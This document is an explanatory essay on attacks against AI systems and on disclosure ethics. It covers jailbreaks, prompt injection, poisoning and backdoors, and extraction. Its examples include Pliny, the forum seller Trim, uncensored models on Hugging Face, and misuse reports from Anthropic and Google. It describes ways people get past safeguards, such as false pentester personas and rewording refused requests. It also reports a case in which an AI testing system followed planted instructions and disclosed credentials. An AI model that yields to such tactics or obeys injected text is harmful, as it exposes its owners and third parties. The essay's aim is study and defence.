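# White hats, black hats and unpublished attacks on AI systems

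## Attacks on AI systems and the words for them

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system behave against the interests of its owner or the public, for example by misreading a road sign, explaining how to build a weapon or revealing private records. Computer security has old names for two groups of people who look for ways to do this. White hats want weaknesses fixed or understood, and black hats want to exploit them.

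Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary hacking exploits a mistake in a program or its setup, whereas these attacks exploit the statistical way a model learns from data and can succeed even when the model's code contains no mistakes.

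### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a stop sign with a few stickers on it. A human driver still recognizes the sign, but a car's image classifier labels it a speed limit sign. The classifier turns an image's pixels into a score for each possible label. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel slightly would raise the wrong label's score, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat until the wrong label scores highest. An attacker without a copy can train a substitute model, work out the alteration on that, and try it on the target. This often works because attacks tend to transfer from one model to another.

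Chatbot developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards. Someone who wants forbidden instructions might present the request as part of an academic exercise. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) points out that such attacks require no access to a model's parameters or training data, only the prompt box that every customer sees. Some jailbreaks work for one or two prompts, as the think tank CNAS (2026) notes, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, single out universal jailbreaks as the main concern because anyone who has one can use it for one forbidden request after another.

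The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but is more often the victim in prompt injection. The attacker plants text in material that a model will read, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose an assistant sorts a person's email, and a stranger sends a message that tells it to forward the rest of the mailbox. If the assistant complies, the stranger can read the mail without logging in to the account. The damage depends on what the model can reach, and developers now connect language models to company databases, web browsers and command lines. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack "indirect prompt injection" and use "prompt injection" for direct attacks by users as well.

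Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes some of the training data so that the finished model will fail in a way that suits the attacker. Spam filters were among the first targets. A spammer who gets misleading messages into a filter's training data can make the filter misclassify later mail, and Vassilev and colleagues date the published attack to 2008. In a variant called a backdoor, the attacker adds a particular pattern to the poisoned samples. The model then works normally until that pattern appears in an input, so the tampering is hard to notice in ordinary testing. Models trained on text from across the internet are exposed to poisoning because anyone can post text there.

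Extraction attacks recover the model itself or the data it was trained on. An attacker can in special cases rebuild a model to machine precision by sending carefully chosen queries and studying the answers, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). An attacker might also query a medical model to work out whether a particular patient's record was used to train it, which could reveal a diagnosis, or get a language model to repeat passages from its training data.

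### Flaws, vulnerabilities and repairs

The broadest word for what can be wrong with an AI system is *flaw*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker. For example, a chatbot that gives wrong doses of medicine to people who ask in good faith has a flaw. The narrower term *vulnerability* means a weakness that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. Someone can know that a model is weak against a certain style of prompt without having a prompt that works, and this difference matters a good deal when people argue about what to publish.

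Whether something counts as a vulnerability depends partly on its surroundings. Spring and colleagues, who worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University body that handles vulnerability reports, borrow a co-author's example that buildings had no vulnerability to aeroplanes before aeroplanes were invented. Similarly, stickers on stop signs became a security matter only once cars began to read the signs. An old, harmless weakness in a model can thus become a vulnerability when somebody connects the model to a new tool, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

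A *patch* changes the software to remove the vulnerable part. A *mitigation* leaves the cause in place but makes an attack harder or rarer, or limits the harm. Spring and colleagues give the example of a network service with a known weakness, which a careful administrator keeps off the open internet so that strangers cannot reach it. Most of what developers do about jailbreaks is mitigation. They add separate classifiers, smaller models that scan the main model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. MLCommons holds that nobody can prevent jailbreaks completely, only reduce their frequency and effects. These statements are compatible if "fix" means closing off one known route, or a family of similar routes, in a model that still has others.

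A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the party able to fix it does not yet know about. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* records competing meanings. One requires the vulnerability to become public before the vendor hears of it, while another requires only that it become public before a fix exists, whether or not the vendor knew. CERT/CC's guide to disclosure avoids the term altogether. The narrow sense is more useful here because it depends on what the defender knows. The definition of an *unpublished attack* also depends on this, since it is an attack that its finder or a closed group knows about and the target's defenders do not. A jailbreak that a researcher has sent privately to the developer is therefore not an unpublished attack, even if the public never learns of it.

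### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. A *threat model* describes that attacker. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) divides it into the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The goal may be to make the system fail for everyone, give a particular wrong answer, reveal private information or, if it is a generative model, provide help that the developer has forbidden. Capabilities range from control over the training data, source code or model parameters to only being able to send queries and read the replies. The strategy is how the attacker uses their knowledge and capabilities.

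Two communities use the term in different senses, as Spring and colleagues observe. For people who defend working systems, a threat model comes out of investigation: it describes what attackers have done or demonstrably can do. For machine-learning researchers it is a stipulation, set down at the start of a paper so that the mathematics has something to work on. The most popular one concerns adversarial examples. Let *x* be the original input, *δ* the attacker's change to it and *f* the model. The attacker succeeds if

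*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*,

where ‖*δ*‖ₚ is a measure of the size of the change and *ε* is a small limit. On one common choice of measure, the condition is simply that no pixel may change by more than *ε*. The limit stands in for the idea that a person would not notice the difference, and it lets researchers compare attacks and defences precisely. Spring and colleagues object that it rarely matches life. A computer generally lets someone alter a file or does not, and an intruder who can alter it has no reason to stop at changes smaller than *ε*. The objection does not make the research wrong. It does mean that a successful attack in a paper is evidence of what someone could do under stated conditions, and weak evidence of what criminals are doing.

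Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its design, its parameters and its training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. *Gray-box* attacks fall in between. These terms are unrelated to "white hat" and "black hat", which describe people and their purposes. A white hat who tests a commercial chatbot through its public website is carrying out a black-box attack, while a criminal who has stolen a company's model files and the details of how the model was trained can carry out a white-box attack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has most of the advantages of a white-box attacker, though usually not the training data. Spring and colleagues prefer "full-access" and "query-access", which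 avoid some of this confusion, but the colour terms are still in common use.

A threat model that covers only the AI model can also mislead. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that a deployed model is one component of a larger system, with other software before and after it and sometimes human reviewers. They describe Facebook's defenses against spam, where a spammer may not learn whether, when or why the system reacted. This poor feedback makes it hard to improve an attack step by step. A chatbot's reply, by contrast, shows the attacker within seconds whether an attempt worked.

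### Who hears about an attack

People in computer security have argued for decades about whom the finder of a vulnerability should tell. One policy is to tell only the vendor, the company responsible for the product, which may then warn its customers in private. Supporters hope that attackers are less likely to hear of the problem if few people know, but CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* calls this approach often impractical for widely deployed or open-source software, because no vendor can reach all the users one by one. Under full disclosure, the finder tells everyone everything at once, typically with a working exploit, so that users can protect themselves and put pressure on the vendor, but attackers get the same information on the same day. Under coordinated disclosure, now the normal practice, the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, after allowing time for a fix. The security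 writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Debating Full Disclosure* that telling the vendor first remains a good idea only as long as the vendor knows that publication may follow. Before people routinely published bugs, he recalls in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, software companies denied that the bugs existed and did not bother to fix them.

Machine-learning researchers often post papers describing new attacks before peer review, and usually without telling the people whose systems are affected. Spring and colleagues called this a "zero notification paradigm" in 2020 and predicted that it would conflict with the customs of security work. The practice was still common five years later. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024, and found none that declared a coordinated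 disclosure. About half did not discuss ethics.

That zero needs careful interpretation, because many of the 80 papers attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old public ones, with no obvious vendor to notify. Some researchers may also have warned a company without mentioning it. The sample came from language-processing venues, so it missed work such as a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on stealing part of a commercial language model, which was published only after OpenAI had learned of the problem and responded. Still, Lent and colleagues found that even the papers attacking newer commercial models did not mention warning a vendor. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of research on hacking agents built from language models, similarly found that 17% of the papers had bypassed a model's safeguards without reporting this to its provider.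 It attributes this to researchers treating the bypass as a by-product of their work.

Some researchers give reasons for not notifying developers. *ADVERSA* (2026), which reports jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withheld the exact prompts and notified none of the three companies, on the ground that the general techniques were already well known and that it had found no new technical vulnerability. This argument has some force, since a developer may learn little from a warning about a familiar weakness. But to block a particular prompt, a developer needs the prompt itself, and neither the public nor the companies received the prompts without asking.

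A paper posted without warning still reaches the developer, though no sooner than it reaches everyone else. Other finders tell nobody. Some of them hope that malicious people will never find the same weakness, while others mean to use what they have found or sell it. Spring and colleagues note that a vulnerability kept for use or sale may enter the public catalogues only after defenders detect attacks that use it. Evidence on the results of such silence is scarce because, as CERT/CC explains, the vulnerabilities are hidden from public view. What do defenders fail to learn when the finder of an attack says nothing, and what could change that?

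## Who counts as a white hat or a black hat

Whether someone is a white hat or a black hat involves three separate questions: why they attack a system, whether they have permission, and what they do with the finding. People often merge these questions by picturing a white hat as someone who publishes weaknesses and a black hat as someone who hides them. A hired tester who wants a chatbot made safer and hands in a report is a white hat on all three counts, but many of the people who now attack AI systems fit that label on some counts and not on others.

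### Purpose, permission and what becomes of the finding

A white hat looks for vulnerabilities to get them fixed or understood, and stays within agreed or lawful limits. A black hat looks for vulnerabilities, or buys them, to exploit them against the owner's or the public's interest. Both definitions depend on purpose, and the definition of a white hat also depends on permission, but neither depends on whether the person publishes what they find. Someone who means well but breaks the rules fits neither definition, and security people often call them a gray hat.

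Permission can come from the owner or from the law. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a chatbot for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, even if the person asking intends to report the result. If only the owner's consent counted, much independent research on jailbreaks would not qualify as white-hat work. But breaching a company's terms is not necessarily a crime, and a researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own computer does not intrude on anyone's service.

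Claims of permission are also easy to invent, and a model with access only to the text of a conversation has no contract to check them against. The security company Trend Micro tracked a Russian speaker known as bandcampro, probably a cryptocurrency fraudster, who used a language model to pass as an American veteran. To get past the model's safeguards, he began by claiming to be an "authorized pentester", or penetration tester, someone who tries to break into a system with the owner's agreement.

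Purpose combined with publication gives four cases:

| | Published | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Benign purpose | A researcher posts a jailbreak on social media | A researcher tells only the developer, or nobody |
| Malicious purpose | A criminal posts a tutorial on a forum | An extortionist uses a working method and tells nobody |

The usual picture covers only the top left and bottom right of this table, but the other two cases are common. In *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a LessWrong forum post, a researcher who had shared a universal jailbreak with AI companies publicly described it only in outline, for fear that someone would reconstruct it. A business can also keep findings private. 0DIN, which Mozilla founded, collects jailbreaks through a bug bounty. According to CybersecTools' directory entry *0DIN Multi-Model Guardrail Jailbreak "Correct Me*, 0DIN's public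 notices give a summary, while paying subscribers get the full prompts. When one jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 made the news in June 2026, 0DIN announced in *One jailbreak made headlines* that it already had 11 that worked.

Criminals publish when they have something to sell or a reputation to build. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a Russian-language user called d4rm3an, who claimed on a dark web forum the day after Fable 5's release to have extracted and bypassed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Anthropic (2025) reported a real case like that of the extortionist in the table, in which a criminal used its programming agent, Claude Code, to extort money over stolen data from targets in several countries. That criminal had no reason to tell anyone, and the public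 knows of the case because Anthropic detected it.

A defender cares about whether the developer knows of a finding, which the table's columns don't quite capture. A private finding may be known to the developer or only to its finder. Security companies read criminal forums, so a boast there may reach the developer within days. A well-meaning researcher who keeps quiet can therefore leave a developer worse informed than a criminal who advertises. A finding can also change columns. 0DIN (2026) lists a jailbreak of three Claude models, credited to its finder, Monica Muranyi, with a disclosure date of 19 August 2025 and a publication date of 11 August 2026. It moved from the right column to the left after almost a year.

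### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an anonymous jailbreaker who has spent years posting ways to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Grok and Claude. The news site Infobae, citing *Time* magazine, reports that Pliny began to publish after several companies ignored private warnings. That is close to Schneier's argument that vendors act on private reports only when publication may follow. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* describes a jailbreak prompt that Pliny posted when GPT-4o was OpenAI's current model. Anyone could copy the prompt into ChatGPT, and it worked until OpenAI, which now had the exact text, blocked it.

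Whether Pliny has permission varies by occasion. In August 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models with a $500,000 challenge for researchers who reported new risks. Pliny posted a jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). GPT-OSS is open-weight, so anyone could test it without using OpenAI's service. Pliny also turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic, but has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

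Pliny's purpose is harder to settle. Pliny's stated aim is to show people the risks before malicious actors exploit them, and Pliny also argues that users have a right to know the hidden instructions that govern a model's answers. *Jailbreaking AGI*, a sympathetic Latent Space podcast, calls Pliny's 28-member group BT6 a "white-hat hacker collective" and praises its refusal to "lobotomize" models for safety. Someone who thinks the safeguards are a mistake doesn't particularly want them repaired. Pliny's purpose can still count as white hat, because the definition includes people who want a weakness understood, but this is a stretch if the main aim is to get rid of the safeguards. Judged by permission, at least some of Pliny's work seems better described as gray hat.

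On 24 July 2026 Pliny departed from the usual practice by announcing a universal jailbreak but withholding the method for a disclosure period. It is unclear whether the developer received the method during that time, whether a fix followed, or whether Pliny has since published it. If the developer did receive it, this was coordinated disclosure with an early public notice; if not, it was a publicly announced but unpublished attack. Such a notice could even help attackers a little, because they can infer from it that a search is likely to succeed.

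### Trim and the sale of unrestricted models

In March 2026 a newcomer to a Russian-language cybercrime forum, using the name Trim, posted a free guide to getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, lists six named techniques and quotes Trim's explanation that a new member should earn trust by offering something of value. Another user soon replied in technical detail, confirming the methods. On 21 June Trim came back with a product, AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for weaknesses and uses Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue the serious ones. (Maor dates the guide to 13 March and Infosecurity Magazine, reporting the same research, to 31 March. Maor also puts "nearly three months" between the guide and the product, which fits the later date better.)

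Trim would be a white hat if publishing were enough to make someone one. The purpose test correctly classes Trim as a black hat, since the guide taught forum members how to get malware written and Trim claimed to depend on the methods for income. It is unclear how successful the business became, because the performance claims come from Trim's own posts, and Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells protection against people like Trim. The June post offered free access to the first fifty testers and sought partners to make money from the tool, so it is evidence of a launch but not of sales.

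The tool's instructions to Claude connect this case with Pliny's. Trim described them as adapted from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. Maor doesn't trace the leak. Earlier that month Pliny had released what was allegedly the same prompt, as SecurityWeek reported, along with claims of a jailbreak that Anthropic disputes, and d4rm3an had also claimed to have extracted the prompt. Trim may have got the text from either of them or from somebody else. A document that one person extracts in the name of openness can become part of another person's criminal tool, despite the first person's good intentions.

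Some legitimate products closely resemble criminal ones. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that openly sells access to open-weight models after removing their safeguards. A co-founder argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do, and some security firms find the service useful for red-teaming (attacking a system on the defenders' behalf). Critics expect other customers to use it for harm, and the company does not yet have robust identity checks. Luciferus is a subscription service that a seller advertised on a hacking forum in August 2026 as free of moral or ethical restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), analysts at the security company Sophos suspect, with low confidence, that it runs on Alibaba's open model Qwen. The two products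 may differ little in what they can do, so the purpose test has to apply to people, and a seller who doesn't know who is buying can vouch only for their own purpose.

### Testers, developers and state agencies

A paid tester who has signed a secrecy agreement is the clearest white hat by purpose and permission, but may never be free to publish, because some agreements cover jailbreaks even after the developer has fixed them. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so an attack the developer knows about may also work on the model of a second company that doesn't know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that current agreements do not clearly allow the tester to warn that company.

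The same is true of a developer whose own red team finds an attack and tells nobody outside. Permission is not in question, and the developer can start work on a fix at once. But customers who rely on the product and other companies with similar models learn nothing about the attack. Developers also have reasons for secrecy besides keeping the attack from criminals. They like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting that someone broke through undermines that claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite legal scholars who warn that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting risks, since the record might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. A company with that fear might not write the finding down, and even its own engineers could then lose track of it.

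A state agency that stockpiles vulnerabilities is harder to classify. Its work may be lawful, and it sees its purpose as protecting the public. But it intends to use the vulnerabilities, which it can do only while they remain unfixed. It is therefore not a white hat, because a white hat wants a weakness fixed or understood. It meets part of the black hat definition because it acts against the owner's interest. Whether it also acts against the public's interest depends on how it uses the access and how likely criminals are to find the same weakness while the agency keeps it secret.

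An example from phones, not AI, shows some of the incentives in the trade that supplies such agencies. In June 2026, Paradigm Shift, a Barcelona firm that makes hacking tools for governments, published a working exploit for older iPhones. The weakness is in code built permanently into the chip, so no software update can remove it, and an attacker needs to connect a cable to the phone. RBC-Ukraine's *Проблема у самому чипі*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, explains that such publications have become rare because exploits fetch high prices and Apple closes the ones it hears about. It adds that the large companies selling phone-unlocking tools to police probably have similar methods already. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) says the firm published the exploit to document the danger and add to public understanding, which are a white hat's reasons. Chawake's *usbliter8 lawsuit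 forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (2026) reports that within about six weeks a judge had ordered the exploit offline in a lawsuit that accuses a researcher of stealing trade secrets. Firms in this market also treat exploits as property, and the person who finds one may not be the one who decides whether to publish it.

### Attacks that protect people from a system

A state agency can argue that it attacks an owner's system for the public's benefit, and people under state surveillance can argue the same. Suppose someone slightly alters the photos they post of themselves online so that a facial recognition system can no longer match the photos to their face. The altered photos are adversarial examples, or poisoned data if they end up in the system's training data. Strictly by the definition, this person is a black hat because they exploit a weakness against the owner's interest, whether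 or not the harm is justified.

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) asked in *Adversarial for Good* why mainstream researchers so seldom work on tools of this kind. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work. The team searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "attack" and "robust", checked the 154 results by hand, and kept the 91 that were about attacks that interfere with a model, or about defences against such attacks. Of these, 88 had an impact statement, and at least two team members read each statement, looking for the assumptions that robustness (resistance to attack) is good whatever the system is for and that attackers are bad and defenders good.

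Albert and colleagues found the assumption about robustness in 62 of the 88 statements. It was absent from 11, and they could not tell in the other 15. The assumption about attackers and defenders was less common. It appeared in 38 statements, while 8 rejected it and 42 gave no clear view. Their abstract attributes both assumptions to "most" of the researchers, but 38 out of 88 is only 43%. Those 38 are a large majority only of the 46 statements that took a position.

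Other reasons for caution are that the statements were compulsory and that 58 of them mainly repeated the paper's conclusions, so they may reflect what authors thought the conference expected more than what they believed. The people who classified the statements were also making the argument. Even so, the robustness result is hard to dismiss, since an author who had doubts about protecting every system could have mentioned them in a sentence. Many did think about misuse. The harm they named most often, in 23 statements, was to security, usually because an adversary might use the published attack, but far fewer asked whether the system under attack deserved protection.

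Albert and colleagues object that a more robust facial recognition system is also harder for the people it watches to resist. They want researchers to treat some models as the adversary. Two years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) took up the idea and reported that most work in the field still did not prioritize socially beneficial uses. It counts an attack as being for social good if it has a legitimate human rights or humanitarian motive, and asks that the resulting systems bring no new kinds of harm to society. This definition depends heavily on who decides what is legitimate, because an altered photograph can hide a fugitive as well as a dissident. Albert and colleagues' objection is strong against the assumption that all robustness is good, but much weaker when applied to a jailbreak that obtains instructions for a weapon, because the safeguards in that case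 protect the public rather than watch it.

### What each group has reason to look for

Researchers get credit for new attacks whose success they can measure. A paper needs a result that earlier papers lack, preferably a quantified one, and 0DIN scores its jailbreaks on each model and names the people who found them. Fame is another reward. Pliny built a reputation on universal jailbreaks and tends to post about new models within a day or two of release, when interest is highest. These rewards favour general attacks on well-known models over patient combinations of old tricks or tests of whole working systems, where success is hard to score.

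Old tricks can work very well, however. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The researcher on LessWrong cited the lack of novel techniques as a reason it was safe to publish an outline, and *ADVERSA* cited it as a reason not to notify the developers. Lack of novelty also makes an attack less attractive as a research topic, but it doesn't matter to a criminal.

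A criminal's first priority is a cheap attack. Trim's guide pointed readers to a $4 black-market key for using Claude, free alternatives, and a $3-an-hour rented server for running a model without safeguards. At those prices, a criminal has little reason to spend weeks inventing a method and can instead try familiar ones until one works.

Reliability matters more for some crimes than for others. Trim claimed that one technique succeeded 90% of the time. If an automated tool has to make ten requests in a row at that rate, and the outcomes are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A tool builder therefore has good reason to look for a more reliable technique. Someone who needs a single answer can try again, at least until the developer notices the account. Researchers who report a single success rate for an attack may thus overstate or understate its usefulness,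 depending on the crime.

The value of secrecy also depends on the criminal's business. A fraudster who uses a jailbreak has reason to keep it secret, because the developer will block it if they find out. A seller has to advertise to attract customers, and the advertisements also alert security companies. Like researchers, sellers want attention and want to be early with the newest model. Services like Luciferus avoid part of the problem by offering a model without safeguards. Help Net Security explains that such a model stays useful longer than a jailbroken ChatGPT, because it never had restrictions that a vendor could restore. The forum price was $35 to $75 a month, probably for a less capable model than the newest commercial ones. Buyers who accept that don't need to find jailbreaks.

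Money can also move a finder from one group to the other. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate and well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell it on a black market. It is hard to know how often this happens, because most of the evidence about criminals' incentives comes from their advertisements and from the security companies that collect them, so it over-represents people who want customers. A criminal who found a reliable jailbreak and used it for fraud without telling anyone would probably not appear in this evidence.

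## What malicious attackers are known to use

Outsiders learn about malicious attackers from forums where criminals trade advice, AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned, and attacks that defenders intercepted. All of these sources overrepresent people who talk or get caught. Most of the evidence also concerns people who must get past a model's safeguards to get its help with some other crime, such as fraud or hacking. Evidence of criminals who attack an AI system to rob its owner is newer and scarcer.

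### What criminals tell one another

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts that criminals and hobbyists wrote on forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and found 97,895 threads that began after 1 November 2022, at the start of the month ChatGPT came out, and up to 10 December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read about 3,200 of them closely: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model picked out as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

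About a fifth of the threads the language model picked had nothing to do with AI, and it put nearly all the others in the wrong category. Hughes and colleagues add that its selection alone would have given a misleading picture, because it favoured long discussions of coding over the petty money-making schemes that fill most of the forums. The other two samples corrected for this, and the team read so much more that they are unlikely to have missed an active trade in new attacks on these forums.

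They did find a lot of interest in what they call "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards and often as specially trained for crime. WormGPT is the best-known example. Most posts about these services asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Few described any practical use, and many reviewers complained that the code didn't work without a lot of expert help. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with these tools. In 2024, people who said they had developed one of these services complained about their press coverage and admitted that the product was just a chatbot without restrictions. It ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, and they said anyone could get results at least as good from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

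Talk of Dark AI declined from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots instead. By the end of that year they were frustrated with this too, because methods had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or a few days. Many users reported, however, that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter safeguards. Some went back to well-established jailbreaks for open-weight models on their own computers, where no developer can interfere, but those models were slower and much less capable. One user described jailbreaking as ordinary social engineering (manipulating people into breaking rules), in which the attacker starts with an innocent topic and gradually approaches the forbidden one. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards do some good even when people can get around them, because the extra effort keeps criminals from working at scale.

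They also write that new classes of vulnerability or exploit rarely if ever come from the criminal underground, which lacks the money, research skills and equipment to develop them. University researchers, security companies and governments develop most of them. This claim comes from earlier research on cybercrime in general, not from the 97,895 threads, so the threads don't prove it, though they are consistent with it. The team found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting, and hardly any discussion of practical attacks on the AI systems that businesses had adopted. But the claim covers only new classes of exploit, and an unpublished attack could belong to a class that is already known.

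Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. The archive covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups, and they deliberately left out states and serious organized crime. The search terms were English words and product names, which would miss a Russian post that wrote "Claude" in Cyrillic. The team replies that if criminals were making large gains from AI, a secondary market in tools and guides would normally have appeared on the forums. That inference is reasonable for tools that keep working after many people have bought them, but weaker for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that everybody on a forum knows about may no longer work a week later.

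### Models that need no jailbreak

Services like Luciferus offer models without safeguards. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Testing every model was impractical, so they started with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and a set of labelled training datasets, then traced which other models people had built from these. They identified 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 of the 11,598 and found that all were uncensored.

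About three-quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies of other models, so the total overstates the variety available. It still shows how easy safeguards are to remove. One common technique disables the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. In the team's tests, models modified this way answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with about 13% for the originals.

To find out whether criminals use these models, Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums, Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums, for 1,124 keywords taken from the models' names. The search returned 16,106 listings. Filtering for terms related to language models and checking the rest by hand left 32, which named 61 uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications such as WormGPT. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a free equivalent at home, and one of them shared a script for doing so.

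The 32 cannot be divided by 16,106 to estimate how much criminal activity involves uncensored models, because the 16,106 listings came from a keyword search and are not a sample of what happens on the forums. The 32 are better understood as a minimum, because the search would miss a seller who conceals which model a service runs on. The team found a sexual role-play service that had renamed its models for this purpose. An earlier investigation, which Lin and colleagues build on, traced 212 malicious services to only eight underlying models, so different brands can run on the same model.

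Lin and colleagues describe the abuse of uncensored models as widespread, noting that 25 of them have more than a million downloads each. But downloads are poor evidence of crime. The most popular, with over 19 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its maker released without moderation and that people download for many reasons. Of the 52 websites the team confirmed were running uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The study shows that criminals can easily get an unrestricted model, but not how many do. Those who do can run it where no developer is watching.

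### What AI companies see on their own services

Companies that run the more capable commercial models can monitor how criminals use them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state groups, extortionists, spyware vendors and propagandists. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common each kind of misuse is.

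When Claude refused a request, these users often reworded it. One user, whose account Anthropic traced to a Turkish technology company, was building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia. When Claude identified one of the project's documents as material for political defamation, the user negotiated blander wording and continued with the same aim. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator wanted to score a radio station's journalists on their political loyalty. Claude objected to the political element, so the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The same operator also tried to get Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When that failed, the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead.

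Attackers also often use false identities. In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for the company, reported that people had posed as security researchers or as students in a hacking contest to get help that Google's model Gemini would otherwise refuse. Google used what it learned to strengthen both its classifiers and the model itself. Attackers were still using similar stories half a year later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, describes a hacking group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for weaknesses in internet routers. It also describes Android malware that sends instructions to Gemini from the victim's phone, beginning with a harmless persona meant to get past the safety filters. Bandcampro's claim to be an authorized penetration tester was much the same trick. Google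 does not always make clear which of these attempts worked, so they are better evidence of what attackers try than of what succeeds.

Many of the methods in these reports target the company's ability to recognize a customer rather than the model itself. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Iranian propagandists, whose country Anthropic blocks, signed up using foreign phone numbers and connections that hid their location. Google Threat Intelligence Group found Chinese-linked hackers experimenting with software that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them, and with tools that spread requests over a pool of accounts. When an attacker has many accounts, banning one does little to stop them, and no single account shows the whole pattern of requests.

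Stolen access works even better. Companies that build products on a model connect to it with an API key, a kind of password for software, and careless programmers often leave these keys in public code. Anthropic explains that a thief who finds one can sell it or run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's traffic with the owners' own. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks. One attacker in that circle also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker was extorting, which suggests that reporting a bug through the proper channel doesn't prove the sender is a white hat.

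Criminals have also begun to attack AI systems directly. One Russian-speaking group that used to rob hotel-booking companies planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would process. The system followed the instructions and disclosed its credentials, including keys for several companies' models. Researchers had publicly described this method, called prompt injection, for years. The group then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, adjusting them slightly for each target. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, but all of them failed. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services that connect customers to several models at once.

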